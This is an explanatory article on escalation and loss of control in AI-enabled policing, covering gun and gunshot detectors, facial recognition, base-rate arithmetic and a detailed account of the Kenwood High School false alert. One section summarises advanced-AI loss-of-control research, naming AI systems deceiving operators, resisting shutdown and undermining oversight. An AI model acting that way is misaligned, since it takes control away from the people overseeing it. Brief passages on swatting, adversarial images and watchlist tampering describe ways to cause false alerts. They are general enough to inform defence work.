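# Escalation and loss of control in AI-enabled policing

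## What AI does in police work, and what escalation and loss of control mean

Police forces, and the security staff of schools, shops and stadiums, use artificial intelligence (AI) to spot weapons on camera, match faces, read number plates, forecast crime, draft reports and fly drones. Most of these systems only turn pictures, sound or records into an estimate, and a person is then supposed to decide what to do about it. People in many other trades act on software's estimates, but police officers may lawfully respond to one by stopping people, searching them, locking them up or pointing a gun at them.

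Nobody has a full count of which forces use which tools. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) is a survey by the research organisation RAND for the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank. It found little comprehensive data on adoption in the United States, but enough documented cases to conclude that use has outpaced shared standards for testing and oversight. It defines AI broadly, including older statistical tools and some that only follow fixed rules. This seems right for this subject, since an officer who acts on a warning is in the same position whether a neural network or a points table produced it.

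### What comes out, and who gets it

McCarthy and Eira (2020), in *Towards Responsible AI Innovation*, a joint report of INTERPOL and a United Nations crime research institute, sort police AI tools by technology into audio, images, language, and resource planning. Warren and colleagues sort them by the job each tool does in the justice system. For tracing how a tool's error affects what police do, it is more useful to sort tools by what they produce and who receives it. A gunshot sensor and a program that matches voices on a prison phone line both process sound, but a sensor alert can lead to a patrol car being sent within minutes, while a voice match goes to an investigator who may leave it for a week. A camera that detects guns shares almost no technology with a gunshot sensor, but alerts from both can go to the same dispatcher.

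The most urgent output is an alert, a message that an AI system may have found a weapon, a gunshot, a wanted vehicle or a wanted person. In gunshot detection, for example, microphones around a city pick up a bang, software classifies the sound and works out where it came from, and the alert goes to dispatchers and patrol units. A dispatcher can send a car, check for a second source such as an emergency call, or take no action. If there was no gunshot, the alert was false.

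A candidate identity is slower. In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator has a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop camera, and searches it against a database of faces. The software returns one or more people who look similar. The investigator can treat a name as a lead and go looking for independent evidence, or can treat it as the answer. (Live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, belongs with the alerts, because it calls for a decision while the person is still walking past.)

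Crime forecasting software uses records of past crime to estimate where and when more will occur, and a supervisor uses the resulting map to decide where patrols go. Some tools score people instead of places. Warren and colleagues describe officer safety systems that use past incidents and contacts to flag a person as a higher risk to police. An officer who reads that flag on the way to a call can ask for backup, keep a distance, or arrive expecting a fight.

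Errors in AI-written text can be hard to catch, even though text looks like the mildest output. In Heber City, Utah, police have been testing a program that writes reports from officers' body camera recordings. Warren and colleagues recount that one draft had an officer turning into a frog because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing on a television in the background. The officer can correct the draft before it becomes the official account that prosecutors and courts rely on. But a false statement that a suspect "reached towards his waistband" is much harder to notice than the frog, particularly for a tired officer at the end of a shift.

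Last, a system can act physically, as when a drone takes off and steers itself to the address of an emergency call. A pilot or supervisor gets the video and can take over or call the drone back, but the system has already acted by the time anyone sees what it is doing. Software that chooses its own steps towards a goal would go further. As of May 2026, Warren and colleagues knew of no criminal justice tool whose makers claimed it could do this. They advised against using such a tool because it could make it unclear who is responsible for lasting harm.

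These outputs overlap. A gun alert is usually based on a score for how much an object looks like a gun, and the system reports a detection when the score is above a threshold. Turning the score into an alert discards information, so a patrol car can receive the same "possible gun" message whether the object barely cleared the threshold or cleared it easily.

### Three kinds of escalation

"Escalation" covers several different things in discussions of policing, and it pays to keep them apart because they do not have the same cure.

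In one kind of escalation, the response to an alert grows more forceful as it passes from person to person. A guard glances at a screen and phones someone, a dispatcher sends cars, and officers get out with guns drawn. In October 2025, armed police surrounded a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after a detection system flagged the student's bag of crisps as a gun. This can happen even when each person acts reasonably, since a dispatcher who hears that there may be a gun in a school can hardly send nobody.

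Escalation of the error occurs when one mistake becomes the input to the next step, and the doubt that came with it tends to get lost. This can happen without any confrontation if an official relies on a wrong entry in a file. Warren and colleagues cite the plaintiff's complaint in *Williams v. City of Chicago*, a 2022 federal lawsuit, which alleges that reliance on a gunshot alert contributed to a wrongful arrest and almost a year in detention before trial. They also write that when a system wrongly labels someone as a threat, the error can cascade into later decisions about that person, who may never learn that the label exists and may have no way to appeal against it.

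Conflict escalates when each side reacts to the other. Suppose an AI system leads officers to believe that a person has a gun. They arrive, shout and take aim. The person has no idea why, and turns to run or reaches for a phone, movements that an armed person might also make. The conflict then escalates without further input from the AI system.

The difference matters most when somebody discovers the mistake. A stand-down message, which cancels an alert and tells everyone who received it not to act, can halt a growing response if it arrives in time. It does not correct a false entry that has already spread through three databases, and it may be useless at the scene, where officers are watching a person's hands rather than a screen.

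### Two meanings of loss of control

In police work, loss of control is best understood operationally, as the state in which the people responsible for a system cannot understand, stop or reverse what it sets in motion before someone comes to harm. Timing is important to this definition because officers who find a bag of crisps where they expected a gun may regain control within minutes, but by then they have already pointed guns at a teenager. Responsibility is also shared, so the camera company's reviewer, the school's security staff, the dispatcher and the officers may each control their own part without anyone controlling the whole response.

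Writers on advanced AI usually mean something more dramatic by loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines it as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or undo the unwanted results. The report is concerned with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and with software agents, AI programs that use tools to carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Its warning signs include deceiving operators and resisting shutdown. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than a hundred experts, uses a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining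 control is extremely costly or impossible.

A gun detector in a school does none of this. It does not plan, it operates within its limits, and a caretaker could unplug it. A critic could fairly say that the failures in policing are ordinary error and bad procedure, and that calling them "loss of control" only makes them sound grander.

The definitions overlap because both depend on whether the people in charge can still prevent, limit or undo the outcome, not on the machine's goals. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point to accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where complex systems behaved in ways that exceeded their operators' ability to intervene. They call this an established engineering challenge, yet they describe AI loss of control as hypothetical. The two statements are consistent if the hypothetical problem is an AI system that escapes its limits and the established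 problem, which is the one that applies to policing, is an operator who cannot keep up with events.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they gradually lose control themselves. Their chapter deals with the active form and mentions the passive one only in a footnote, but the passive form is much closer to police work. Police work still differs in scale, because they have in mind the broad adoption of AI across a society, whereas a police force can lose control in handling a single alert.

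One idea in their account of the active form does carry over well. How dangerous a system is depends partly on where people put it: how critical the surroundings are, what channels it has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do. Suppose a gun detector that shows a picture to a guard is connected to the police dispatch system instead. The software makes the same mistakes at the same rate, but more people must now act correctly to contain a mistake.

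### In the loop, on the loop, and the time there is to act

The usual answer to such worries is that a human remains involved. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, begins its definition of human oversight with "the active involvement of at least one human operator". That phrase doesn't specify what the operator's involvement can achieve, which depends on the arrangement. A system with a human in the loop can't act until a person approves the action, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person supervising it steps in to stop it.

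Imagine that a camera system at a school takes an umbrella for a rifle. The times below are invented.

| Time (min:sec) | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The alert goes to a reviewer and nobody else | The alert goes to the reviewer and the police dispatcher together |
| 0:30 | Nothing moves | The dispatcher sends a patrol car |
| 0:40 | The reviewer sees an umbrella and rejects the alert, which ends there | The reviewer sees an umbrella and sends a stand-down message |
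| 5:00 | Nothing happens | Officers arrive and draw their guns, unless the message has reached them |

The intervention window is the time between an AI output and the first act based on it that cannot be undone. In the right-hand column it lasts five minutes. Sending a patrol car does not close the window, because the car can turn round, unless it hits someone on the way. Pointing a gun at a student does close it. The reviewer took forty seconds, which leaves four minutes and twenty seconds for the correction to reach the dispatcher and then the officers. That is plenty of time for a radio call, but not enough if the message goes to an inbox that no one is reading.

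The process in the left-hand column is safer on these facts, but that depends on the reviewer being right. An approval step offers no further protection once the alert is approved. If the reviewer approves it at 0:40 and someone else recognises the umbrella a minute later, the correction has to reach officers who are already on their way, just as in the right-hand column.

Official labels can hide which arrangement is in force. Warren and colleagues tag every tool in their taxonomy as fully automated, requiring human review, or decision support only. They count the last two as having a human in the loop, and they have no tag for a human on the loop. But an alert system that only "supports" a dispatcher may work in practice like the arrangement in the right-hand column, because cars start to move while someone is still checking the alert.

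The time available to correct an AI output varies widely with the kind of output. It may be seconds or none for a drone that steers itself, but it can be days for a face match, up to the arrest. A draft report can be corrected until someone relies on it. A crime map has no single point after which correction is too late, because it guides one patrol after another.

A long window helps only if someone can use it. *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a summary of EDPS guidance by the American law firm Fox Rothschild, lists conditions for effective oversight, including that operators have the information to judge an output and the authority to override it without fear of repercussions. Lawyers at another firm, DLA Piper, warn that a governance document may keep a person "in the loop" while the real workflow gives that person too little time to do the job.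 A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, questions whether a human's presence in an automated process brings accountability or is largely symbolic.

Those two worries call for different remedies. If machines are too fast for anyone to check the output and pass on the result in time, the remedy is to slow the system down or hold its output until someone has approved it. Extra time would help very little if people already have enough and still fail to stop the error, whether because of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it), because the correction goes to the wrong person, or because nobody thinks that cancelling is their job.

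In principle, one can tell these explanations apart in each case by comparing the length of the window with the time needed for a check and a stand-down message. Wrongful arrests after face matches are already evidence against speed being the whole explanation, because a search of stored photographs does not force an investigator to make an arrest within minutes. Warren and colleagues count at least seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them of Black people, drawing on a 2024 article by the Innocence Project, an American organisation that works to free wrongly convicted people.

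## Where false alerts come from, by accident and by design

A gun detector can make very few mistakes and still send mostly false alerts, because almost nothing its cameras record contains a gun. How badly this affects a system depends on how rare its target is, where its threshold is set, and who checks the result.

### From camera frame to alert

Omnilert's *AI Gun Detection Technology* describes the product that flagged the bag of crisps at Kenwood High School. The software finds a human body in the video and searches the area around it for anything that resembles a firearm. It then tracks the body and object together over successive frames. The vendor or the customer sets the threshold the object's score must pass.

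A person then checks the picture. According to Omnilert's *Real-Time Human Verification*, the reviewer gets a full still image, a close-up of the suspected gun, a short clip and a map, and can call the police, lock doors and sound alarms with a tap or click. The reviewer may work for Omnilert, another monitoring firm or the customer.

Baltimore County seems to have had two layers of review. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) mentions only the school system's own safety staff, who validate or cancel each alert. But a complaint filed in November 2026 by the students detained at Kenwood, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, alleges that Omnilert's monitoring team had already approved the image. Omnilert's spokesperson had given a similar account a year earlier in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false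 alarm at school*, saying that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company forwarded it within seconds.

The vendor's reviewer passed an image that the county's staff rejected about two minutes later. Accounts differ on what triggered the false alert. The Baltimore Banner reports that a company spokesperson pointed to the lighting on the bag, while Maryland's Inspector General for Education pointed to the student's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers at hip or pocket level, as many harmless objects would.

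### The arithmetic of rare guns

Suppose a system examines N cases, where a case is one sighting of one person on one camera. Let b be the base rate, the fraction of cases with a gun really in view. Let s be the detection rate, the fraction of those guns that set off an alert, and f the false alert rate, the fraction of cases without a gun that set one off anyway. The cases with guns then produce bsN alerts, and the rest produce (1 − b)fN. Divide the true alerts by all the alerts and N cancels, which leaves the share of alerts that are true:

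P = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

When guns are rare, P depends mostly on how b compares with f. In an invented example, a detector checks ten million sightings, of which 100 show a gun. It catches 90% of the guns and gives a false alert in one gunless sighting out of 10,000. That produces 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so P is 90/1,090, or roughly 8%. At the entrance of a shooting range, where one sighting in a hundred shows a gun, P for the same detector would be about 99%.

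A reviewer helps by lowering f. If the reviewer throws out nine in ten of the false alerts and passes every real gun, 90 true alerts and 100 false ones remain, and P is still only 47%. Real reviewers will also reject a few real guns, which lowers s. Their job is hard because they see only the pictures that the software rated most gun-like.

Moving the threshold changes s and f together. The table uses the same ten million sightings and 100 guns, and its detection and false alert rates are again invented.

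| Threshold | Guns caught | Guns missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (s = 99%, f = 1 in 1,000) | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Middle (s = 90%, f = 1 in 10,000) | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| High (s = 60%, f = 1 in 100,000) | 60 | 40 | 100 | 38% |

No setting eliminates both false alerts and missed detections. A better detector can reduce both at once, but whoever uses it still has to choose how many of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

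EFF, an American digital rights group, reports that New York's subway trial of weapon scanners made by Evolv recorded 2,749 scans, with 118 false positives, twelve knives and no guns. The scanners wrongly flagged only about 4% of the people without weapons, but even if all twelve knives set off an alarm, about nine in ten alarms were false. Nobody can calculate s, the share of weapons the scanners detect, because nobody knows how many weapons passed through unnoticed.

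Advertised error rates need a unit. Omnilert promises "near-zero false positives" in *Seamless Integration of Leading AI Gun Detection and Full-Scale Emergency Management*, which could be true per image even if a customer receives false alerts all day. According to Intel, Omnilert's competitor ZeroEyes analyses more than three billion images a day. At one error per hundred million images, its reviewers would have more than thirty errors to catch each day.

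### What Baltimore County's figures measure

The Inspector General's report puts the number of cameras at 9,500, according to The Baltimore Banner's summary, though the school system itself gives the number as "over 7,000". The software has sent staff thousands of alerts since the district bought it in 2023, and fewer than 1% required anyone to alert the police. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, told WMAR-2 News that the county gets twelve false positives a day. He did not explain how he had counted, but the figure is easy to believe. Spread over 9,500 cameras, it amounts to one false alert per camera about every two years, a rate that a shopkeeper with one camera might consider nearly perfect.

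Others soon turned the "fewer than 1%" figure into a false-positive rate. According to WSVN, the lawsuit refers to a finding that more than 99% of alerts were "false positives that did not require a police response". The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* drops the qualification and says the Inspector General found that 99% of alerts were false positives.

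These are different measures. An alert may need no police because the software mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, or because it correctly detected the holstered pistol of the school's own police officer. Realistic props fall in between. Omnilert mentions play rehearsals and "senior assassin" games, in which American school-leavers hunt each other with toy weapons, and a detector that flags a convincing replica has arguably done what its buyer paid for. The share of alerts in which the software mistook a harmless object for a gun must therefore be somewhat below 99%. I guess it is not very far below, but I can't confirm that from the public figures.

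The figure can also mislead in the other direction. "Required alerting law enforcement" describes a decision to alert police, who may have found no gun on some of those occasions. The Kenwood alert is presumably among the 99%, since safety staff cancelled it, but armed officers still came.

Vendors rarely publish a breakdown of false alerts by cause. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025), companies also keep their false alert rates private, so the public learns them only where schools do their own counting. School officials in Lawrence, Kansas, did this for Gaggle, a program that scans students' files and messages. They judged almost two-thirds of some 1,200 alerts over ten months to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework.

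An alert's confidence score measures how strongly the image resembles the guns in the software's training pictures. Turning that score into the probability of a gun requires knowing how often guns appear where the camera is. The complaint alleges that the Kenwood alert had a score of 90%, which a principal or police officer could easily misread as a nine-in-ten chance of a gun.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the developers tuned the score on a test set in which half the pictures showed guns, and that nine in ten of the pictures scoring 90% did. A score of 90% then multiplies the odds of a gun by nine. In the test set, the odds rise from even to 9 to 1. At a school where one sighting in 100,000 shows a gun, they rise only to about 9 to 100,000, a chance of roughly 0.01%. A developer can recalibrate the scores for local conditions, but would need recorded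 sightings of real guns from those cameras, and a school has almost none.

The county's own record allows a cruder check, since staff called for police in fewer than one in a hundred alerts. If a 90% score meant a 90% chance of a gun, and such scores were common, many alerts would have been for real guns.

### Gunshots that nobody can confirm

When a gun detector raises an alert, someone can usually check it by looking at the image again. Alerts from gunshot detectors are harder to check because the sound has already ended. Audits of these systems reach different conclusions largely because officers responding to so many of the alerts find nothing at the scene.

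In ShotSpotter, the best-known system, software classifies each sound, then an employee of the company (now called SoundThinking) listens to the audio and decides whether to alert the police. This review, which the company designed to take under a minute, removes most of what the sensors detect. The figures below therefore describe errors that both the software and the reviewer missed.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of them, or 9.1%, the figure the report gives. Among the 41,830 alerts with a recorded outcome, the share is 10.9%.

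New York sorts its outcomes into more categories. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (June 2024), officers responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%) and classed 47 as unfounded (5%), meaning they had found another cause, such as firecrackers. The other 771 (82%) were unconfirmed.

The share of alerts that were true could be anywhere from 13%, if all 771 unconfirmed alerts were false, to 95%, if all of them were real shots that left no trace. SoundThinking has long claimed an accuracy of 97%, a figure that Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021) set against the Chicago findings. The figure is based on errors that police customers report to the company, so a bang that nobody explained counts as a correct alert. Critics count such alerts as false.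 Tuccille (2026), in *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them*, quotes a report by Jonathan Hofer of the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, which puts "false-positive rates" above 80% in major cities. New York's rate is that high only if unconfirmed alerts are counted as false.

Real gunfire often goes unrecorded. A bullet may land where nobody looks, and people may not call. The Chicago report cites 2016 Brookings Institution research that found only 12.4% of shooting incidents in Washington, DC, led to an emergency call about gunfire. But that research used ShotSpotter data to count gunfire. If many of the alerts were false, the percentage is low partly because residents had nothing to report, which makes it weaker evidence that unconfirmed alerts were real.

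Newer work has not closed the gap. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice (2025), at Duke University, evaluated a pilot in Fayetteville, North Carolina, using data that did not record whether officers had confirmed a gunshot. *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech* (Ramjee and Wong, 2026) found that 798 of 5,853 alerts in Detroit, or 13.6%, led to the recovery of at least one firearm, and that only two led to an arrest. The study is still under peer review, and a recovered firearm is again a different measure from a confirmed shot. Detroit's police have given conflicting figures, crediting the system with 78 arrests in 2025 at one council meeting and 256 at another.

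I think the true share is well above 13% and well below 97%, and that nobody can currently narrow that range much. A city could narrow it by having officers search for casings much more carefully than usual after a random sample of alerts.

The New York contract also shows how a buyer can encourage false alerts without meaning to. It set a target of 90% for the following measure:

published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

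A false alert counts as a published alert, so it raises the score. In January 2022 the company published 102 alerts in Manhattan, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed two, so it scored 84% and failed. If it had also sent the police alerts for 100 car backfires, it would have scored 91% (202/222) and passed. The company lost two weeks' fees for a borough if it missed the target there in two months of a quarter, but faced no penalty for sending officers to a backfire. A vendor that responded to those terms would choose a low threshold for publishing alerts.

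### Faces on a watchlist

Live facial recognition does much better by this measure. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and received roughly 2,000 alerts, ten of them false, according to its annual report. About one alert in 200 was false, or about three for every million faces scanned.

The formula explains part of the difference. Around one face in 1,500 set off a correct alert, so people on the watchlist were far more common in those streets than guns are in schools. The force also chose a strict threshold. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software at a slightly more lenient setting for a report published in 2023. It found a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 pictures, and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. The software compares each face with every entry on the watchlist,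 so each added entry creates another chance of a false match. A force that triples its watchlist should expect about three times as many false alerts from the same crowd.

Officers can also check a face match on the spot by asking who the person is, so the count of false alerts is far more reliable than any available for gunshot detection. The count leaves out missed matches, which nobody sees. A correct alert does not always justify an arrest, and the force made 962 arrests from its about 2,000 alerts.

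Eight of the ten errors involved Black people, though ten is a small number to draw conclusions from. The laboratory had found that false alerts disproportionately affected Black people at lower thresholds. Lowering a threshold can therefore change who is affected by errors as well as how many errors there are.

### When a missed gun costs more

Vendors and police forces defend false alerts by arguing that missing a real threat is worse. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". This is surely a good reason to tolerate some false alerts, and almost any parent would accept many of them if it meant finding one gun in time.

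The argument has to apply to each lowering of the threshold, though, and not to detection in general. In the table above, lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 30 more guns but adds 900 false alerts, which is worthwhile if a missed gun does more than 30 times the harm of a false alert. Lowering it from middle to low catches nine more guns but adds 9,000 false alerts, so a missed gun would have to do more than 1,000 times the harm. Someone could reasonably accept the first change but not the second.

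The harm of a false alert depends on the response to it. Even a ratio of 1,000 to one is well worth accepting if each false alert takes only ten seconds of a reviewer's time, but the case for a low threshold is much weaker if a false alert sends officers with drawn guns to a group of teenagers, because the officers might kill one of them. Omnilert's argument is therefore sound for alerts that stop with a reviewer, which is how the company says its system should work.

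A missed gun is a reason to lower the alert threshold only if a lower threshold would have caught it and the warning would have helped. In January 2025 a student opened fire at Antioch High School in Nashville, where Omnilert's software was running but did not flag the gun. The company says the gun was not visible to the cameras, and if so, no threshold would have made a difference. A survivor has since sued. NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company* reports the allegation that the company knew, or should have known, that camera angle, distance and lighting limited the software. David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, doubts more generally that such warnings help. He says in Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* that he has never seen a school shooting in which the problem was a lack of notification.

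The New York police argue that responding faster to gunshots saves lives. The New York City Comptroller's auditors found that officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 98 seconds sooner on average than emergency calls about outdoor gunfire, less than the five-minute advantage in publicly available figures. In June 2023, officers spent 426.9 hours on alerts that they did not confirm. That is three and a half hours for each confirmed shooting, or seven hours of officer time if they went in pairs. The time would be well spent if quick arrival regularly saved people from bleeding to death, but there is little evidence that it does. A study of 68 large metropolitan counties, cited in the Chicago report, found that ShotSpotter had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests.

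Besides taking up officers' time, an unconfirmed alert can count against someone who was nowhere near it. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found reports in which officers justified stops partly by the general volume of ShotSpotter alerts in the area.

### Alarms caused on purpose

The analysis so far assumes that errors are accidental and happen at a rate an auditor could estimate. But someone who wants to cause a false alert can choose the time, place and victim, so a low false alert rate in ordinary use offers little reassurance.

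Hoax emergency calls are the best documented example. In "swatting", a caller reports an invented shooting or hostage-taking so that armed police are sent to the victim. This does not require AI. In 2017 police in Wichita, Kansas, shot dead Andrew Finch after a hoax call made in an ordinary human voice. Synthetic voices make such calls easier to repeat and the caller harder to recognise. In 2023 the news site Motherboard reported on an online account that sold swatting calls in a computer-generated voice. A Californian teenager whom journalists linked to that account later pleaded guilty in a case covering more than 375 hoax and threat calls, and received a four-year prison sentence in 2025.

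Copied number plates are common too. British drivers receive penalties for journeys made by a stranger's car carrying a copy of their plate. The camera reads the copied plate correctly, but the alert points to the wrong car. Most people who copy plates want to avoid charges or hide a stolen vehicle, so the trouble they cause the real owner is a by-product. I know of no well-documented case of someone copying a plate to have its owner stopped at gunpoint, although the same weakness would allow it.

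Even a perfect matching system will flag people it shouldn't if its watchlist is corrupted. The clearest documented cases involve governments. In 2018 Thai authorities detained Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer with refugee status in Australia, after Bahrain obtained an INTERPOL notice against him that INTERPOL's own rules on refugees should have prevented. This was an ordinary border check, but a face recognition camera loaded with the same entry would also have identified him correctly. Its alert would have counted as "true" even though he should not have been on the list. As far as I can tell, outsiders could plausibly break into a police watchlist to add a name, but there is no confirmed public example.

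In 2021 hackers gained access to about 150,000 cameras run by the company Verkada, including some in schools, hospitals and jails, and watched and copied footage. Planting false footage to make a detector report a gun would be a further step, and the evidence for anything like it comes from research. In 2017 Anish Athalye and colleagues made a toy turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle. They tested a general-purpose classifier rather than a commercial gun detector, and a human reviewer would have seen a turtle.

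## How a cancelled alert still brought armed police

Three people reviewed the false alert at Kenwood High School on the evening of 20 October 2025 and cancelled it within two minutes. Seventeen minutes later, police arrived and pointed guns at four teenagers. The detector's mistake was ordinary, and staff in Baltimore County had dealt with thousands of alerts without calling the police. At Kenwood, however, the response started again after the reviewers had stopped it.

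### Nineteen minutes

Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting outside the school with Yui-Osa Ogbeide, Devon Thompson Jr and Keith Winfield III for a lift home from football practice. According to IBTimes UK, his coach had given him a bag of Doritos. A timeline published by Baltimore County Public Schools puts the alert at 7:04 p.m. and the cancellation between 7:05 and 7:06. An automatic cancellation notice then went to everyone who had received the alert.

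Eleven minutes passed before the principal, Catherine Smith, contacted John Douglas, the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to a school), at 7:17. The students allege that she had opened the original alert, taken a screenshot of Allen holding the bag, and sent it to Douglas. School hours were over, so Douglas called the local precinct. According to the complaint, he also forwarded the image, and police dispatched officers at 7:21. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

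At least six police cars came, according to the complaint. The students allege that officers ordered all four of them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that officers detained all four but searched only one. The officers found no gun. The same article can be read to mean that the alert was cancelled after the search, but the school system's timeline clearly puts the cancellation before anyone called the police.

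### Who had the alert

The Baltimore Banner reports that Maryland's Inspector General for Education found the alert went to fifteen people, five from the school system and ten from the county police. Press accounts name only four people who saw it in those first minutes or soon after, and do not make clear whether Douglas was one of the original fifteen.

| Who | What they could do | What they did |
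|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's monitoring team | Reject the image or pass it on | Passed it on within seconds |
| Eric Knox, the district's executive director of school safety | Validate the alert, which would bring in the police, or cancel it | Cancelled it with the two colleagues below |
| Laura Marvin-Basta, school safety manager | The same | Cancelled it |
| Christopher Robinson, police sergeant | The same, and warn other officers | Cancelled it |
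| Catherine Smith, principal | Ask the safety office about it, or contact the police herself | Contacted Douglas |
| The other recipients, whose names are not public | Ask about it, or contact the police | Nothing on the public record |
| John Douglas, school resource officer | Ask the safety office about it, or call the precinct | Called the precinct |
| Precinct and dispatch staff | Ask whether anyone had validated the alert, or send cars | Sent cars |
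| Officers at the scene | Look at the picture first, if they had it, and choose how to approach | Arrived with guns drawn |

The district's procedure kept a human in the loop by requiring safety staff to validate an alert before notifying the police, but ten police employees were on the list to receive the alert itself. According to the complaint, the district had configured the software to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's monitoring team approved an image. The district's approval step controlled the formal request for a police response but not who received the image.

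Robinson, a sergeant in the department, had helped to cancel the alert fifteen minutes before the department sent cars in response to it. Lon Engel, the students' lawyer, asked WMAR-2 News why ten other officers, who he said had identified the object as a bag of crisps, did not tell the officers on their way. Nothing published so far shows that ten officers had identified it. Ten people in the department received a message, but some may never have opened it.

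### Missed or overridden

The inspector general concluded that Smith missed the cancellation. She opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector general wrote that zooming in on the student's hand on a phone screen "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". Smith told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff, and heard from police that they had cleared the grounds.

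Engel, the students' lawyer, described Smith's action as a decision, telling WMAR-2 News that she "still overrides the cancellation" and asking whether she had the authority. Other summaries of the complaint are more cautious. IBTimes UK reports the allegation that she did not acknowledge the cancellation notice, which would also be true if she never saw it. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* describes her as someone who should have been told of it. "Overrode" is therefore a stronger claim than most of the reported allegations support, although the inspector general's version seems to depend heavily on Smith's own account.

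No court has decided the question. The students filed suit in Baltimore County Circuit Court on 17 November 2026 (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). Their claims against Omnilert, the county, its board of education, Smith, Knox and police officers include false arrest and negligence.

Some evidence suggests that Smith was unsure what she was looking at. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that the inspector general found she told Douglas the object "might not" be a weapon. This is third-hand and needs confirmation. The complaint also quotes texts sent after the search, in which Douglas reported a "bag of chips not a gun" and Smith replied "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". The laughter is hard to excuse, but the reply would make sense from someone who had wanted an officer to take a look and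 had not expected six cars. If she did express doubt, it had been lost by the time officers were responding to a person "with a weapon".

The district says that staff took no further action in Omnilert after 7:06, so the alert was still cancelled there while police drove to the school. Smith did not need to reverse the cancellation, because she could reach the police without using the system. Whether she knew about the cancellation matters a great deal to a jury, and it also affects which fix would work. A clearer notice would help someone who missed the cancellation, but it wouldn't stop someone who read it and disagreed.

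### "Operated as designed"

Omnilert said in October 2025 that its system had "operated as designed", because it detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. Myriam Rogers, then the district's superintendent, agreed that the program "did what it was supposed to do". Both statements are defensible if the system includes only the steps up to the cancellation, where Omnilert said its involvement ended, but they do little to defend the whole arrangement, which included the recipient list, the text messages and the principal's phone.

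Rogers also said that emergency responders are informed after someone verifies a credible threat. The ten police recipients do not fit that description well. The district also gave inconsistent accounts of its own rules. According to The Baltimore Banner, a spokesperson initially said that Smith had followed protocol by alerting the school resource officer, but by Thursday morning had clarified that administrators are supposed to work directly with central security staff. A principal looking at a picture of a possible gun on a Monday evening could easily get the protocol wrong if a spokesperson with days to check it did.

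The dispute over whether Allen's hand or his bag set off the detector has received more attention than it deserves. The two explanations overlap, since Omnilert blamed both "the way it was being held" and the look of the bag. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of crisps. Anyone trying to improve the detector needs to know which feature caused the false alert, but the reviewers corrected the error without knowing this.

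A more serious dispute is whether race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software considers objects and not a person's race or gender. That does not show that its error rate is the same for everyone, which would require comparing false alerts across groups. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have alerted anyone if the boys had been white, a separate question that can't be settled by looking at the software's design.

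### Seventeen minutes to spare

For the people in charge to keep control of a false alert, someone has to recognise the error, and the correction has to reach everyone who could act on the alert, before anyone does something irreversible. Let R be the time the review takes, D the further time until the last person able to act knows of the cancellation, and W the intervention window. The condition is

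R + D < W

At Kenwood, R was two minutes. The alert came at 7:04 and the first officer arrived at 7:23, so W was about nineteen minutes if officers drew their guns as soon as they arrived. That left about seventeen minutes for the stand-down message. An automatic text takes seconds to deliver, but D depends on when people know the alert was cancelled. By her own account, Smith did not know until after the search, and the officers apparently found out there was no gun by searching.

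A quicker review would not have helped, because no patrol car moved until fifteen minutes after the staff cancelled the alert. Cancelling it instantly would have given Smith nineteen minutes after the message instead of seventeen, and Smith would presumably have used the time in the same way.

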